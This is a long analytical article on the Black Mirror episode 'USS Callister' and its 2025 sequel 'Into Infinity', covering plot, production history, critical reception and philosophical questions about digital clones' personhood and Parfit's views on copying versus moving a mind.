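# The Black Mirror sequel "USS Callister: Into Infinity" and its digital clones

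## The 2017 episode and the making of its sequel

*Black Mirror* is a British anthology television series about technology and the people who misuse it. Nearly every episode has its own story and characters. Charlie Brooker, an English satirist and former video-game journalist, created it for Channel 4 in 2011, and it moved to Netflix in 2016. Brooker told Screen Daily that he thinks of it less as a forecast of the near future than as something like *The Twilight Zone*, the American anthology of uncanny tales, with technology in place of the supernatural.

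Netflix released "USS Callister: Into Infinity", a 90-minute episode and the series' first direct sequel, on 10 April 2025. Its main characters are digital clones, which are conscious software copies of living people (their "originals") with the same memories and character. The clones live inside an online space game. The first episode, "USS Callister", released on 29 December 2017, shows how they got there.

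### The story of "USS Callister"

Robert Daly is chief technology officer of Callister Inc., which makes the immersive online game Infinity. He founded the company with James Walton, its chief executive, who gets most of the attention. Colleagues ignore Daly or laugh at him. At home he plays a modified, offline copy of the game, modelled on his favourite old television show, *Space Fleet*, a stand-in for *Star Trek*. In it he captains the starship USS Callister, and his crew are digital clones of people from the office, made from DNA he took without asking. To clone Nanette Cole, a programmer who has just joined the company, he took the lid of her coffee cup from the bin and swabbed it, according to Netflix's recap, *Revisit Black Mirror Fan Favorite 'USS Callister'* (Hatchett, 2025).

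The clones remember their lives outside and feel pain when Daly tortures them. When the cloned Cole refuses to play her part, he removes her face, so that she suffocates without dying, until she gives in. He turns others into monsters. He once cloned Walton's young son, released the boy into space and made the cloned Walton watch. Even death is not a sure escape, because Daly keeps their DNA in his fridge and can clone any of them again.

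Cole's clone then notices that a coming update to the game has appeared in their sky as a wormhole. She expects that flying into it will delete the whole crew, which most of them would prefer to staying. First they need somebody in the physical world to take the DNA from Daly's flat. Oddly, the clones, who are the story's victims, get free by wronging an original. They break into the living Nanette Cole's online photo account and blackmail her with private pictures, and she retrieves the DNA without knowing who is threatening her.

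The cloned Walton burns to death restarting the engines by hand, and the ship goes through. The crew survives the update and comes out in the public version of Infinity, beyond Daly's control, with Cole's clone in command. (From here on, "Captain Cole" means the clone and "Nanette Cole" means the original.) Daly cannot log off from his private version while the system erases it around him. His body sits motionless in his flat, and Brooker has said that he starves there. The first player the crew meets threatens to blow them up.

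### What the cloning device does

Daly feeds a sample of someone's DNA into a device, and a clone appears in the game with that person's body, personality and memories. Nanette Cole's clone has all her memories up to the moment the clone opens her eyes on the ship, as Gizmodo's *The Only Black Mirror Episode to Get a Sequel* points out.

The plain objection is that DNA does not carry memories. A person's DNA sequence is almost entirely set at conception, while memories form later, in the brain, from experience. Identical twins have almost the same DNA but do not share memories. "Your DNA just plain does not contain your memory, period," wrote a viewer in a *Black Mirror* discussion on the Straight Dope message board, who was mainly annoyed because the problem would have been so easy to fix by having Daly hide a brain scanner in his office guest chair. Den of Geek's reviewer of *Black Mirror*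 season 4 joked about the same problem, wondering how anyone gets an entire personality from a trace of saliva.

Futurism's *Dark Future*, a magazine article on how close the technology is, calls deriving behaviour from genes "inefficient, if not impossible". It suggests that machine learning on a large record of what a person thought, said and did would be more promising. Even predicting a face from DNA is difficult. In a New York Times test cited in the article, none of 50 staff members could identify a colleague from a picture generated from DNA, although other tests went somewhat better. Kevin Warwick of Coventry University told the magazine that cloning a mind is hard to imagine now, but he would not call it impossible for ever.

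Brooker and his co-writer, William Bridges, knew that the device did not explain the clones' memories. To account for them, their first draft gave every character a "Grain", an implant from an earlier episode that records what its wearer sees and hears. This would have been only a partial explanation, since a Grain does not store thoughts. Brooker cut the Grains because he thought they added too much detail. In the finished episode, the clone of Shania Lowry, another colleague, simply tells Cole that the device is "a fucking gizmo". The objection about memories is a good one, but it concerns only how the clones are made. Daly's treatment of them would be just as troubling if a scanner had copied them.

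### Digital personhood

The question of digital personhood is whether a mind that runs as software is a person and, if so, what others owe it. "USS Callister" raises the narrower question of whether people can wrong a copy in the way they can wrong a person.

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* imagines a detailed digital copy of you that lives in a virtual world and puts its hand on a virtual stove. The copy processes signals that correspond to burning, cries "Ow!" and jerks its hand away. The FAQ treats it as a philosophical question whether something bad has happened that we should wish to have prevented. Physics and biology would not settle it, because the cry and the jerk look the same whether or not anybody feels the burn.

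*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that there could be artificial beings who differ from humans in no morally relevant respect, and that they would deserve similar moral consideration. According to the paper, the fact that they are not human would not appreciably reduce our duties to them, and having made them would probably add to those duties, much as parents owe their children more than they owe strangers. If this is right and the clones can feel, Daly cannot defend himself by saying that he created them, because creating them increases his obligation to them.

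The argument depends on the words "no morally relevant respect". This would be very hard to establish for a real machine, but a screenwriter can stipulate it, and Brooker more or less does. He told Hatchett that the clones are "effectively humans in a video game".

Even so, Russ Hamer and Steven Gubka, in the book chapter *USS Callister and Non-Player Characters*, think that nobody can be certain Daly's treatment of the clones is immoral without knowing his thoughts, though they find it very likely. Presumably it matters whether he thinks the clones are people or game characters. The plot hints fairly strongly that he thinks they are people. He punishes a father by killing his son in front of him, which would be a strange punishment if Daly believed the father could not grieve.

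David Gunkel, a professor at Northern Illinois University, told Futurism that existing games already differ over whether the player or the company owns an avatar, and that lawmakers would also have to decide whether a conscious one is property at all. Warwick added that a clone and its original would be identical only for an instant, after which their experiences would diverge. This is a reason not to treat the clone as an extension of the original or let the original decide its fate. Another of the magazine's interviewees worried about the effect on the abuser, since cruelty to a digital figure may breed disrespect for humans. That is a reason to object to Daly even if the clones feel nothing, but a weaker one, because it would apply equally to a man who tortured puppets.

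### How critics read the 2017 episode

Reviewers at the time wrote mostly about Daly. Frame Rated called the episode a timely story about psychological abuse at work and toxic masculinity. The Ringer saw in him the sense of male victimhood behind Gamergate, the online harassment campaign against women in video games. The Mary Sue's *"USS Callister" Shows How Toxic Masculinity Keeps Men From Very Things* described him as a fan who had copied the trappings of his favourite show but missed its substance. The Den of Geek reviewer compared him to an internet bully and to a dictator with his own island.

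Brooker preferred the last of these. He told Den of Geek that the idea started on the set of an earlier episode, with the thought that *Black Mirror* had never gone to space. It quickly became a story about someone who copies people into a simulation and imprisons them there. In an interview with VICE, he said that the story was about power and a tyrant, and that Daly resents men and women alike. But in the same answer he said that the women are put in a "non-threatening doll sort of world" while the men become fawning sidekicks, so the critics who wrote about sexism had some basis for it.

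The ending surprised people who knew the series. The Ringer grouped the episode with "San Junipero", a 2016 love story set in a simulated afterlife, as one of the series' rare hopeful ones, and the Den of Geek reviewer counted its ending among the happiest in *Black Mirror*. The same reviewer noticed that during the cheerful chase towards the wormhole, the crew believe they are racing to their deaths. None of these critics questioned that the clones can suffer. The Ringer described them as "fully conscious beings" and went straight on to what Daly does to them.

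"USS Callister" won four Emmys in 2018. Screen Daily reported that it won three at the Creative Arts ceremony, for television movie, picture editing and sound editing. The Los Angeles Times listed Brooker and Bridges as winners of the fourth, for writing for a limited series, movie or special. The Television Academy's *Nominees & Winners* lists HBO's *Fahrenheit 451* and *The Tale* among the other nominees for television movie. By Screen Daily's count, *Black Mirror* had won six Emmys before its seventh season, including the episode's four.

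### From a series to a single film

Most *Black Mirror* episodes of that period left their main characters dead or broken, as Brooker remarked at Netflix's launch event for the seventh season, but this one left them at the start of something. Accounts differ slightly on who first wanted to continue. Brooker told Hatchett, for *'USS Callister: Into Infinity' Twist Ending Explained* (2025), that he wanted to do it again from the moment the credits rolled. Toby Haynes, who directed both episodes, told The Hollywood Reporter that he proposed a series at once and heard that Brooker liked to do fresh ideas. He said that he and the producer Louise Sutton then kept "badgering" Brooker until he saw the scope in it. SlashFilm's *Why Black Mirror's USS Callister Spin-Off Series Never Happened* quotes Haynes's account at length. His version is probably the fuller one, since Brooker also recalled at the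 launch event that Haynes had said it would be fun to carry on with the characters.

The series first became a real possibility while Haynes was directing episodes of the *Star Wars* show *Andor*. He and Brooker talked about it again when he returned to make "Demon 79" for the sixth season of *Black Mirror*, and the executive producer Jessica Rhoades pushed it forward.

Popverse's *Black Mirror USS Callister was almost a standalone Netflix series* quotes Brooker telling The Hollywood Reporter that he planned the sequel in eight parts, then five, then three 45-minute episodes. Even the three-episode version would have run 135 minutes, one and a half times the length of the film Netflix released. As the sequel got shorter, it lost another version of Nanette, which Brooker thought nobody could have followed in 90 minutes. It also lost a sequence in which the clone of Nate Packer, the ship's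 helmsman, pilots the original Packer like a giant exoskeleton and tries to steal things from the office.

Cristin Milioti, who plays both Coles, told Johnston in *Black Mirror's Buzzy Sequel Was Almost Completely Different* that Brooker came up with "three or four completely different plots" for the sequel. Only the clones and their meeting with their originals appeared in every version.

Accounts of what ended the plan for a series differ slightly. Brooker told Deadline about the pandemic, the writers' strike and the work of lining up everyone's schedules, which he called "its own Rubik's cube on a unicycle", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Black Mirror Standout 'USS Callister' Almost Got Its Own Spin-Off Series*. Haynes blamed the 2023 actors' strike, which came when "we were literally about to start". In The Credits' *"Black Mirror" Creator Charlie Brooker on Remaking Reality*, Brooker named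 the pandemic and both strikes. The strikes overlapped, which probably explains why Brooker, a writer, mentioned one to Deadline and Haynes, a director, mentioned the other. Haynes said Rhoades used the stoppage to work out how to get everybody back despite their limited availability, and the answer was a single film. For a while Brooker was unsure whether to release it separately from the rest of the season.

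Brooker wrote the script with Bridges, Bekka Bowling and Bisha K. Ali, who had worked on "Demon 79". Alongside Milioti, the main returning actors were Jimmi Simpson as Walton and his clone, Billy Magnussen as Karl Plowman, Milanka Brooks as Elena Tulaska, Osy Ikhile as Packer and Paul G. Raymond as Kabir Dudani. Jesse Plemons also came back, as a clone of Daly, and Brooker kept his return secret until the release. The crew rebuilt the ship's bridge and put a giant LED screen outside its window, where the 2017 set had a green screen. Rhoades had the actors rehearse elsewhere so they could all walk onto the set together for the first time.

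Michaela Coel, who played Lowry, does not return. According to SlashFilm's *Why Michaela Coel Didn't Return For Black Mirror's USS Callister Sequel Episode*, Haynes attributed her absence to scheduling and said that she was "poised to be in it" until the last minute. The writers had to explain her absence in a hurry, so they added a line of dialogue about the death of Lowry's clone four weeks before the film begins. They gave no reason for the original Lowry's absence from the office.

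When "Into Infinity" opens, Captain Cole and her crew are living among about 30 million human players and robbing them of the credits the crew needs to survive. If a player shoots a clone dead, the clone stays dead. The clones have no gamertag, the label that marks a registered human player, so their victims take them for cheats or glitches and complain on the game's forum. At Callister Inc., the human Nanette Cole begins to look into the complaints.

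## How the clones live and die inside the game

The clones became mortal when they escaped from Daly. In his private version of Infinity, nobody could die unless he ordered it, as Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Jimmi Simpson Has A Fan Theory About His Own Character's Fate* (2018) pointed out. In the public game, anybody with a gun can kill them. Milanka Brooks, who plays Tulaska, asked in What to Watch's *Black Mirror exclusive*: "what if that freedom is their worst nightmare?" Cristin Milioti called the change "a whole new set of rules" in TheWrap's *'Black Mirror' Creator, Stars Unpack 'USS Callister: Into Infinity' Ending*, and imagined that the crew worked it out quickly.

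### Permanent death

A human player's mind stays in their body at a desk, so if their character is shot, the session ends and they can load the game again. A clone has only the character and, according to Film Stories' *Black Mirror series 7 episode 6*, no body in the real world to go back to after dying. A new clone made from the same DNA would presumably not remember the months aboard the ship, so it would do little for the one who died.

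Captain Cole has already watched this happen to Lowry's clone. Hatchett quotes her as saying, "I can still smell her fucking blood." Only five of the crew are left, and Cole fears they will all die.

Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 6 Review* says the clones' mortality gives the film "real stakes", since everyone else on the server can log back in. The reviewer also reasons that viewers already know and like this crew, whereas they have learned not to get attached to new *Black Mirror* characters because most of them come to a bad end. Brooker said in GamesRadar+'s *Black Mirror's USS Callister team says surprise sequel episode in season 7* that it is easy to forget the setting is a game. "To them it's real, obviously," he added.

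### Credits

To stay alive, the crew must buy fuel for their ship with credits, the game's currency. In the opening scene, Captain Cole and Packer's clone rob three players on a snowy planet and get only 34 credits, which will not buy much. Dudani's clone explains that everything costs more because the company is trying to make more money from the game. McCluskey, in Time's *How Black Mirror's Satisfying 'USS Callister' Sequel Builds on One of Its Best Twists*, blames Walton, who has "price-jacked" the supplies to increase profits.

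Even a clone's natural skin costs money in the game. Tulaska's clone, whom Daly had made a blue alien, regained her human colour at the end of the first episode but is blue again in the sequel. Moore explains in *Black Mirror Season 7* that the crew switched her back to alien skin to cure her eczema and now cannot afford her natural skin from the game's shop.

Human players resent the prices too. But a player who cannot afford Infinity can stop playing it.

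SlashFilm's *Black Mirror Returns With A USS Callister Sequel* compares the game with *Fortnite*, an online shooter in which players also drop their loot when they die. One character mentions a "cost of existence crisis", which the reviewer says could be a brief comment on a bad economy, but the review complains that the game world is otherwise only a plot device. That complaint seems fair about the *Fortnite* touches but a little harsh about the prices. The prices turn a likeable crew into robbers, and the robberies lead the originals to them.

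### The robbery of Pixie Bunkin

Captain Cole's next target is a player called Pixie Bunkin, who is alone and carrying 466 credits, nearly fourteen times the previous haul. What to Watch's *Black Mirror season 7 episode 6 recap* has the fullest account. Cole sets off a trap that throws her against a tree, and she breaks her mask and drops her gun. Bunkin stands on the gun and asks where Cole's player tag is, and Cole tells Bunkin to just kill her. Packer's clone shoots Bunkin out of the game first, but she loads back in, and she keeps coming back after he kills her again.

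Meanwhile, on the ship, Plowman's clone has been left in the captain's chair with orders to touch nothing, but has pressed a button that invites other players to a party. A stranger called MetallicaFan turns up and asks why nobody aboard has a tag, then what their favourite Metallica song is. They answer "Exit Sandman" instead of "Enter Sandman". MetallicaFan opens fire, and the crew escape only because Bunkin's credits pay for the jump.

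Bunkin has reason to complain, because she has lost credits she may well have paid for and the robbers have no name she can report. According to TV Obsessive's *Black Mirror S7E6 Recap*, it is unclear whether robbery breaks Infinity's rules, but playing without a tag certainly does, and the original Dudani thinks it should not be possible. Cheating is the obvious explanation, so a sensible player would report the bandits and perhaps hunt them down.

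Captain Cole also has a good case for robbing Bunkin. Bunkin can replace the credits she takes, but without them her crew will drift in space until they die. The clones cannot earn credits honestly because the game gives them only to registered human players. Cole risks her life in each robbery, while the players she robs risk some credits and a few minutes.

Frame Rated notes that the players do not know the crew die for real. Captain Cole did tell three earlier victims that it was not just a game for her and Packer's clone, but any keen role-player might have said the same. Her bleeding when one of them wounded her was better evidence, and another remarked that the game was not supposed to have blood in it. The clones shot him anyway, and he found himself back at his desk. Explaining everything would be dangerous, because Captain Cole expects the company to delete the crew if it catches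 them. So the clones hide, and the players keep shooting at them without guilt.

### Evidence of a crime

Walton takes no interest in the complaints until the original Dudani mentions the missing tags, which mean that the bandits are not paying subscriptions. Then Kris El Masry, a New York Times reporter, comes to interview him. El Masry has body-camera footage from the first person to reach Daly's corpse, which shows a DNA cloner on the desk. El Masry explains that the device is illegal because it makes sentient copies of real people. If such copies are bleeding inside Infinity, the whole company is liable. Walton falsely claims not to know what the machine is for. He once invested in the technology, which, according to Horror Obsessive's *Clones, Code, and Consequence in 'Black Mirror'* (2025), came from the pornography industry.

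The ban is presumably meant to prevent what Daly did, but it puts existing clones in more danger because each one is now evidence that somebody broke it. Horror Obsessive observes that Walton regards deletion as the safest solution and acts only because of his own legal exposure. But a ban on making clones does not make it right to kill them, just as a law against buying children would not justify harming a child who had been bought.

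### The clone who came back

The cloned Walton seems to break the rule about death, because he burned to death in the first episode and is alive in the second. In 2018, Simpson recalled that his fellow actors had objected to Walton's absence from the first episode's last scene. "What? He's just in the air?" they asked, according to Birth.Movies.Death. Simpson thought the absence was essential.

In the sequel, the crew need Walton's clone to help them build a private server, a copy of the game world that no other player can enter. To build it, they must get into the Heart of Infinity, the game's core, which only Daly or Walton can open. Plowman's clone mentions that Walton's clone has a room on the ship, which nobody else had noticed. When the ship passed through the wormhole, it reset itself and made a room for everyone alive at that moment. Captain Cole infers that some part of Walton's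 clone had survived the fire, and that the public game would have brought him back as a new player.

She is right. The crew find him wearing a rag and eating a live animal on a planet that appeared when Daly's computer crashed. His only companion is Rocky, a rock with a face drawn on the front and a hole in the back.

The explanation is convenient but mostly consistent with the rule. The cloned Walton died in Daly's version of the game, where Daly controlled death, and crossed into the public game with the rest of the crew. Lowry's clone died in the public game and has not come back.

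### How the originals find their clones

Nanette Cole has suspected something since the night she broke into Daly's flat. She still carries the coffee-cup lid with her DNA on it, sealed in a plastic bag. She hacks the camera in Walton's office to listen to El Masry's interview. When Dudani leaves a resignation note on his computer, she offers to trace the bandits in his place and asks for access to the complaints.

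Bunkin has attached a video to hers. While Nanette Cole watches it, the original Packer spills coffee nearby and says "sweet goddamn", and then she hears the same words in the same voice from the game. A moment later she sees her own face, unmasked.

She tells Walton that Daly cloned the staff. She has also found that the blackmail call that sent her to the flat came from the copy of Infinity on Daly's computer. So she knows that these clones, including her own, blackmailed her, but she still wants to help them.

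The real Cole uses Daly's computer to find the planet that the crew have found, and she enters the game with the real Walton, who has never played it. He asks whether they are going to kill their clones, and she says no. Captain Cole spots them and fires in their direction, but after introductions all four go up to the ship. The visual effects supervisor James MacLachlan explained in VFX Voice's *Casting a Black Mirror on USS Callister* (2025) that the crew filmed the two Coles and the two Waltons in one shot by using a double for Milioti and a camera rig that could repeat a movement exactly.

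Critics disagree about how much the two Coles have diverged. Horror Obsessive contrasts the original, a cautious, anxious coder, with her clone, a confident leader shaped by danger. Frame Rated thinks both are decent people whose different lives have not fundamentally changed them. These views are compatible, since Captain Cole has gained nerve and authority while her original shows the same concern for the crew within minutes of meeting them.

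### Walton opens fire

The crew ask Walton to let them into the Heart of Infinity. Instead, he grabs a gun and starts shooting. Nanette Cole begs him to stop because the clones are human, and he replies that they are illegal and that it is a game. Plowman's clone puts himself in the way and dies, which gives Captain Cole the chance to shoot Walton. Walton wakes up unhurt in his office and doesn't know how to get back in.

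Nanette Cole has talked with the clones, who remember their old lives and are plainly terrified. She is right to oppose killing them, even without a theory of consciousness, because shooting them to protect a company is indefensible if there is even a fair chance that they feel what they seem to feel. She leaves the game, takes Walton's headset device so that he cannot return, and resigns. He offers her money and follows her out of the building, where a car hits her and puts her in a coma.

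Walton's two reasons are hard to reconcile. The clones are dangerous to him because they legally count as sentient copies of real people. If they were only characters in a game, El Masry would have no story. To be consistent, Walton would have to believe that the law is wrong and that he is deleting software before a court can mistake it for people. He could believe this, but nothing he does suggests that he has thought about it. He could also believe that the clones are people and value his freedom above their lives, in which case the shooting would be murder by his own standards.

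Simpson's remarks suggest something less deliberate. He told TheWrap that he drew on real technology billionaires, including Elon Musk, who in his view indulge their egos without considering the effect on others. He said men like Walton do not lie awake feeling guilty because "they're not thoughtful people". He was less specific with Moon in TV Guide's *Black Mirror's Jimmi Simpson Says He Drew Inspiration From Elon Musk*, where he said he had three men in mind but named only Musk, and invited viewers to supply "whoever your three guys are". He guessed that it would take at least a year in prison to break Walton's belief that he is in control.

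The cloned Walton lost that belief much sooner. Simpson told TheWrap that cloning knocks the character "back down to Earth", and that the clone has come to see himself as a member of humanity "as opposed to running it". Since Daly made him, the clone has watched his son's clone die and given his own life for his colleagues, while the original went on running the company. The two now want opposite things for the crew, which is probably the film's best evidence that a clone is a person in his own right.

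### A game that nobody can pause

The Daily Beast's *The Only New 'Black Mirror' Episode Worth Watching* finds gaps in the logic of both episodes. In the first, the clones can walk around and talk while Daly has the game paused, and in the sequel, they can phone their originals. The calls are perhaps the smaller problem, since ordinary software can place a call over the internet. But pausing a game normally stops the program from computing what happens next, so minds that run inside it should stop too.

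The reviewer thinks the sequel partly fixes this by moving the clones into a huge online game that is always running and full of players. That is right, but the fix applies only to the sequel. The move also takes away the clones' one comfort in Daly's version, the breaks they got when he went to work, because someone is always playing Infinity.

This is quite different from how GamesRadar+'s *With USS Callister, Black Mirror season 4 proves it understands video games* described the first episode's ending. Dudani's clone was delighted to have an "infinite, procedurally generated universe at our disposal", where software keeps producing new worlds to explore. The article called the public game a "liberated playground" and suggested that this might be the most technophilic *Black Mirror* story so far. It argued that games could flourish without Daly's selfish values.

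In the sequel, Daly's private universe is gone, and Dudani is explaining why fuel costs so much. Inverse calls the clones "off-the-grid players in a brutal video game". The hopeful reading still works for Bunkin, who gets her adventure and can go to bed afterwards. But it didn't account for the company that owns the game and can raise the prices, or for the clones having nowhere else to live.

The Daily Beast nevertheless finds that the sequel takes a hopeful view of gaming, as a place where people can be their best selves. Captain Cole is a fair example, since she learned to lead inside Infinity. When Walton's shooting is over, she still has four crew members to get out of the game, now including his clone.

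## The cloned Daly, and the choice between copying and moving a mind

After the shooting, the cloned Walton tells Captain Cole that the Heart of Infinity contains a clone of Robert Daly, who has been building the game's planets alone for twelve years. He works in a replica of the garage where the original Daly developed the game. The crew cannot set up their private server without him, so Captain Cole has to ask for help from someone who has her torturer's face and early memories.

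### Who made the clone

A flashback shows Walton and Daly at work in the real garage. Walton wants an ever bigger game, and Daly complains that there is only one of him to check every detail. According to TV Obsessive, this gives Walton the idea of using the DNA cloner he had funded to make a digital Daly, who could write code around the clock. Moore adds that the cloning company was one of Walton's failed businesses.

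Accounts differ on Daly's part in the cloning. Hatchett, writing for Netflix, says that Walton cloned him, as do TheWrap and What to Watch. McCluskey says the two men used the technology together, Moore says Daly agreed to it, and Den of Geek says Walton forced Daly to create the clone. Netflix's version is probably the safest, and it doesn't rule out that Daly agreed. If he did, the clone would remember agreeing, and presumably expecting to be the one who went home afterwards.

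The original Daly never visited his clone. Reactor's *Digital Doubles Halve the Grief* (2025) rejects the idea that he took the clone for a program running in the background. The essay argues that, given how he tortured his crew, he must have known exactly whom he had left in the game.

A clone who works around the clock for twelve years puts in about 105,000 hours, or roughly fifty years of forty-hour weeks. On screen the work looks almost pleasant, as a flat landscape curls up into a planet, but the clone has had no visitors before Captain Cole. MacLachlan told VFX Voice that he modelled the effect largely on scrolling on a phone.

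### A prisoner who wants company

The cloned Daly tells her, "Sometimes I think Mr. Walton exploited me" (quoted in Den of Geek), and he is plainly right. Frame Rated sees him as another of the enslaved digital minds that recur in *Black Mirror*. Reactor traces them back to "White Christmas" (2014), in which a company copies a woman so that the copy can run her household. When the copy refuses, her trainer makes her live through six months in a minute, until she is desperate for something to do. Horror Obsessive supposes that the pornography industry wanted the cloner for a similar reason, to use copies of performers forever, as Walton used a copy of a programmer.

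TV Obsessive thinks the garage scenes justify the sequel, if anything does, because viewers can feel sorry for a Daly who has not yet hurt anybody. This Daly is astonished when Captain Cole tells him what his original did. Reactor calls him a "gentle, lonely god" and points out that he never experienced the game's success or his colleagues' disregard, which supposedly turned the original cruel. He turns cruel anyway, but this is poor evidence that the cruelty was in Daly all along, because he has spent those years in solitary confinement.

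Cristin Milioti gives the confinement more weight. In TV Insider's *Cristin Milioti on Whether ‘Black Mirror’s ‘U.S.S. Callister’ Will Get Another Sequel*, she calls this Daly the scarier of the two because the original might have made a friend who could help him, whereas the clone has god-like powers and nobody. She told TheWrap that his behaviour is inexcusable even if you understand where it comes from. SlashFilm's *Black Mirror Season 7 Finds A Way To Make The Show's Most Despicable Villain Even Worse* also judges him worse than the original, and describes it as a relief that Captain Cole kills him before he reaches "full-on mad god mode".

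Den of Geek's reviewer reads the garage as a comment on Silicon Valley's founding myth, in which the founders of companies such as HP, Apple and Google start out in humble garages and promise a better world. The reviewer says that Daly switches from helping to exploiting the moment he realises he has power over a woman. This seems slightly off, because he has had complete power over her since she walked in, and he switches when she refuses him. McCluskey's phrase "nice guy syndrome" fits better. It usually describes a man who is kind to a woman because he believes she will then owe him something, and who turns nasty when she disagrees.

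The cloned Daly's fear of being alone forever is reasonable and gives him a serious grievance against Walton, but no claim on Captain Cole.

### The offer

Captain Cole asks the cloned Daly to move her and the whole crew to a hidden, secure private server in the cloud. He agrees and produces a floppy disk that will move them. Then he asks whether she would rather just leave.

Captain Cole already knows that the original Nanette Cole is in a coma, because a doctor answered the original's phone, described severe brain trauma and told the crew to come and say goodbye. The cloned Daly now brings up a view of the comatose woman and says he can put Captain Cole's mind into that body, but doing so means the game will wipe the ship and everybody on it. Moore describes a green disk that sends the captain to the hospital and a red one that sends the crew to safety.

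Cole chooses the crew. Milioti thought that most people in her position would choose to escape, according to *If You Play Out The Real Scenario*, a repost of ScreenRant's report on a press roundtable. The cloned Daly then reveals that he was testing her with a dilemma from an old episode of *Space Fleet*, in which the captain made the same choice. A third disk, which is blue, will put Captain Cole in the hospital and the crew on their private server.

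Meanwhile, Walton has paid the original Dudani to tell him how to get back into the game. He knocks out his own clone and takes his place on the bridge, where he gives himself away by handing Packer's clone a coffee order and not remembering Packer's first name. But he manages to invite every player the crew has robbed. He then leaves the game to watch as a spectator, and the players arrive to destroy the ship.

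In the garage, the cloned Daly says he will copy and paste everyone. Captain Cole, a programmer, corrects him, saying that if he is transferring them, it should be cut and paste. Daly admits he wants to keep her and promises to treat her well. The four possible operations would leave different numbers of people in different places.

| Operation | Captain Coles afterwards | Crew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
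| Green disk | One, in Nanette Cole's body | None |
| Red disk | One, on the private server | One of each, on the private server |
| Blue disk, copy and paste | Two: one in Nanette Cole's body and one in the garage | Two of each: one on the private server and one on the ship |
| Blue disk, cut and paste | One, in Nanette Cole's body | One of each, on the private server |

As TV Obsessive points out, copying would leave the crew on the ship to die even though their copies were safe. It would also leave Captain Cole where she is. Reactor notes that the garage is even smaller than Daly's old ship and much easier for him to control.

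The original Daly did something very similar when he used the lid of a coffee cup to copy Nanette Cole. She went home that night knowing nothing about it, while her copy woke up as his prisoner. This time, the woman in the hospital would remember asking for a transfer, find herself in a bed and conclude that it had worked. Nobody outside the garage would have a reason to look for the version of her still inside it.

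### Whether moving differs from copying and deleting

When you move a file from one disk to another, the computer copies it to the new disk and then erases the original. If cutting and pasting a mind works the same way, Captain Cole might be asking to die when she demands it.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit used imaginary machines to study this problem. Karpus and Strasser (2025) explain his best-known case in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*. A teleporter scans your body, destroys it and sends the data to another machine far away, which rebuilds you cell by cell. The person who steps out has your memories, beliefs, intentions and fears. Parfit thought this would be "about as good as ordinary survival".

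Parfit reached this view by denying that there is a soul, or any other extra fact, that makes you the same person from one day to the next. There are your brain and body, and psychological connections such as remembering an earlier experience or still holding an earlier belief. You may have few direct connections to yourself at the age of five, but an overlapping chain of strong ones joins you to that child. Parfit called such connectedness and continuity "relation R", and he held that any cause of it would do, including a machine. He thought that relation R, which comes in degrees, is what matters in survival, rather than identity.

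Parfit also imagined a newer teleporter that scans the traveller without destroying him, so he stays on Earth and can talk to his replica on Mars. They cannot both be the man who walked in, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. Karpus and Strasser cite Parfit's branching cases as examples of what he called empty questions. You can know everything that happened to the bodies and minds involved and still have no answer to "which one is he?", because there is nothing further to discover.

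None of the critics quoted so far applies Parfit's account to the garage scene, but copy and paste works almost exactly like his newer teleporter, and cut and paste works like the ordinary one.

If Parfit is right, moving a mind doesn't differ in any way that matters from copying it and deleting the original immediately, because everything worth keeping carries over. A delay would make some difference. If the original Captain Cole lasted another hour in the garage, she would have an hour of thoughts and fears that nobody else inherited.

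You could instead hold that a person survives only if the same body, or the same running program, carries on. On this view, cut and paste kills Captain Cole and wakes up somebody else who has her memories. She would survive copy and paste, but as the captive of Daly, who can remove her mouth when she argues. She has already chosen deletion over life with him once, at the wormhole.

Captain Cole's refusal is justified on either view. On Parfit's account, the relation that matters connects her as closely to the captive as to the woman in the hospital, so she has as much reason to dread the captive's future as to want the other woman's. On the rival view, the captive is Captain Cole herself. Even if the captive were a stranger, the cloned Daly would still be arranging to keep a conscious person locked up for company.

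If the rival view is correct, cut and paste would kill all four of the crew, and Captain Cole insists on it without asking what they think. She has a decent excuse, since the players outside are about to kill them anyway.

### The end of Infinity

The cloned Daly tells her to stop pleading and then takes away her mouth. She draws her gun, and he lifts her and smashes her into the wall. She grabs his prized Bargradian cutlass, a *Space Fleet* weapon, and throws it into his head.

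His death sets off a kill switch that starts to delete the whole game. The disks have scattered across the floor, and Captain Cole gets one into the drive just as the players are about to destroy the ship. Walton, watching from the office, celebrates until a fatal error fills his screen. Infinity and all its backups are gone. Walton spends three months on the run before the FBI arrests him.

Captain Cole wakes up in the hospital. Hatchett calls this a transfer, but waking up would have seemed the same to her if her mind had been copied. Moments later, the kill switch erased the garage. It would also have erased any Captain Cole still there, leaving only the one in the hospital, as moving her mind would have.

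The crew should be on their private server, but they are inside Captain Cole's head, still aboard the ship and looking out through her eyes. They work this out before she does, and already know where she is when they ring her mobile phone. Moore thinks this may have been lucky, because the kill switch would almost certainly have reached any private version of the game too. That is plausible but less certain than Moore suggests, since Cole had asked for a separate, secure server.

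### Two Nanettes in one body

Brooker told Hatchett that, "rather than just overriding" her original, the captain is "kind of merging with her real self". He thinks the clone had become a capable leader while the original lagged behind, and that the merger makes Nanette "whole again". Reactor also describes the ending as a kind of reintegration.

The captain could have merged with the original Nanette Cole only if some of Cole's mind was left, which is unclear. According to Hatchett, the cloned Daly describes Cole as essentially brain-dead. If Daly is right, the captain has moved into Cole's body without merging with anyone. One way to tell would be to ask the woman who wakes whether she remembers resigning from Callister Inc. and stepping into the road, since only the original Cole did those things.

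Nanette Cole did not agree in either case. She was unconscious, and nobody had ever asked her. This is also the second time her clone has used her without permission, having blackmailed her in the first film.

In the captain's defence, doctors operate on unconscious patients in an emergency because they presume that the patient would want to live. On Parfit's account, the captain was about as close to survival as Nanette Cole could still get, since the two shared every memory up to the day of the cloning. Cole had also gone to some trouble to keep the clones alive. But wanting to help them is very different from offering one of them her body, with four colleagues inside it.

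The captain's choice was probably forgivable, because everyone involved would otherwise have died. Brooker's reason for liking the merger is weaker. He says it closes a loop because the original was "definitely not as accomplished", and Reactor jokes that she is a "buggy version 1.0". But being a shy programmer rather than a starship captain doesn't weaken her right to her own body.

### The crew behind her eyes

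Three months later, the crew have decided to make the best of it. Packer's clone is now captain. They give Nanette some privacy, and in return she puts on *The Real Housewives of Atlanta*, which they watch through her eyes. She says she is making progress on getting them out.

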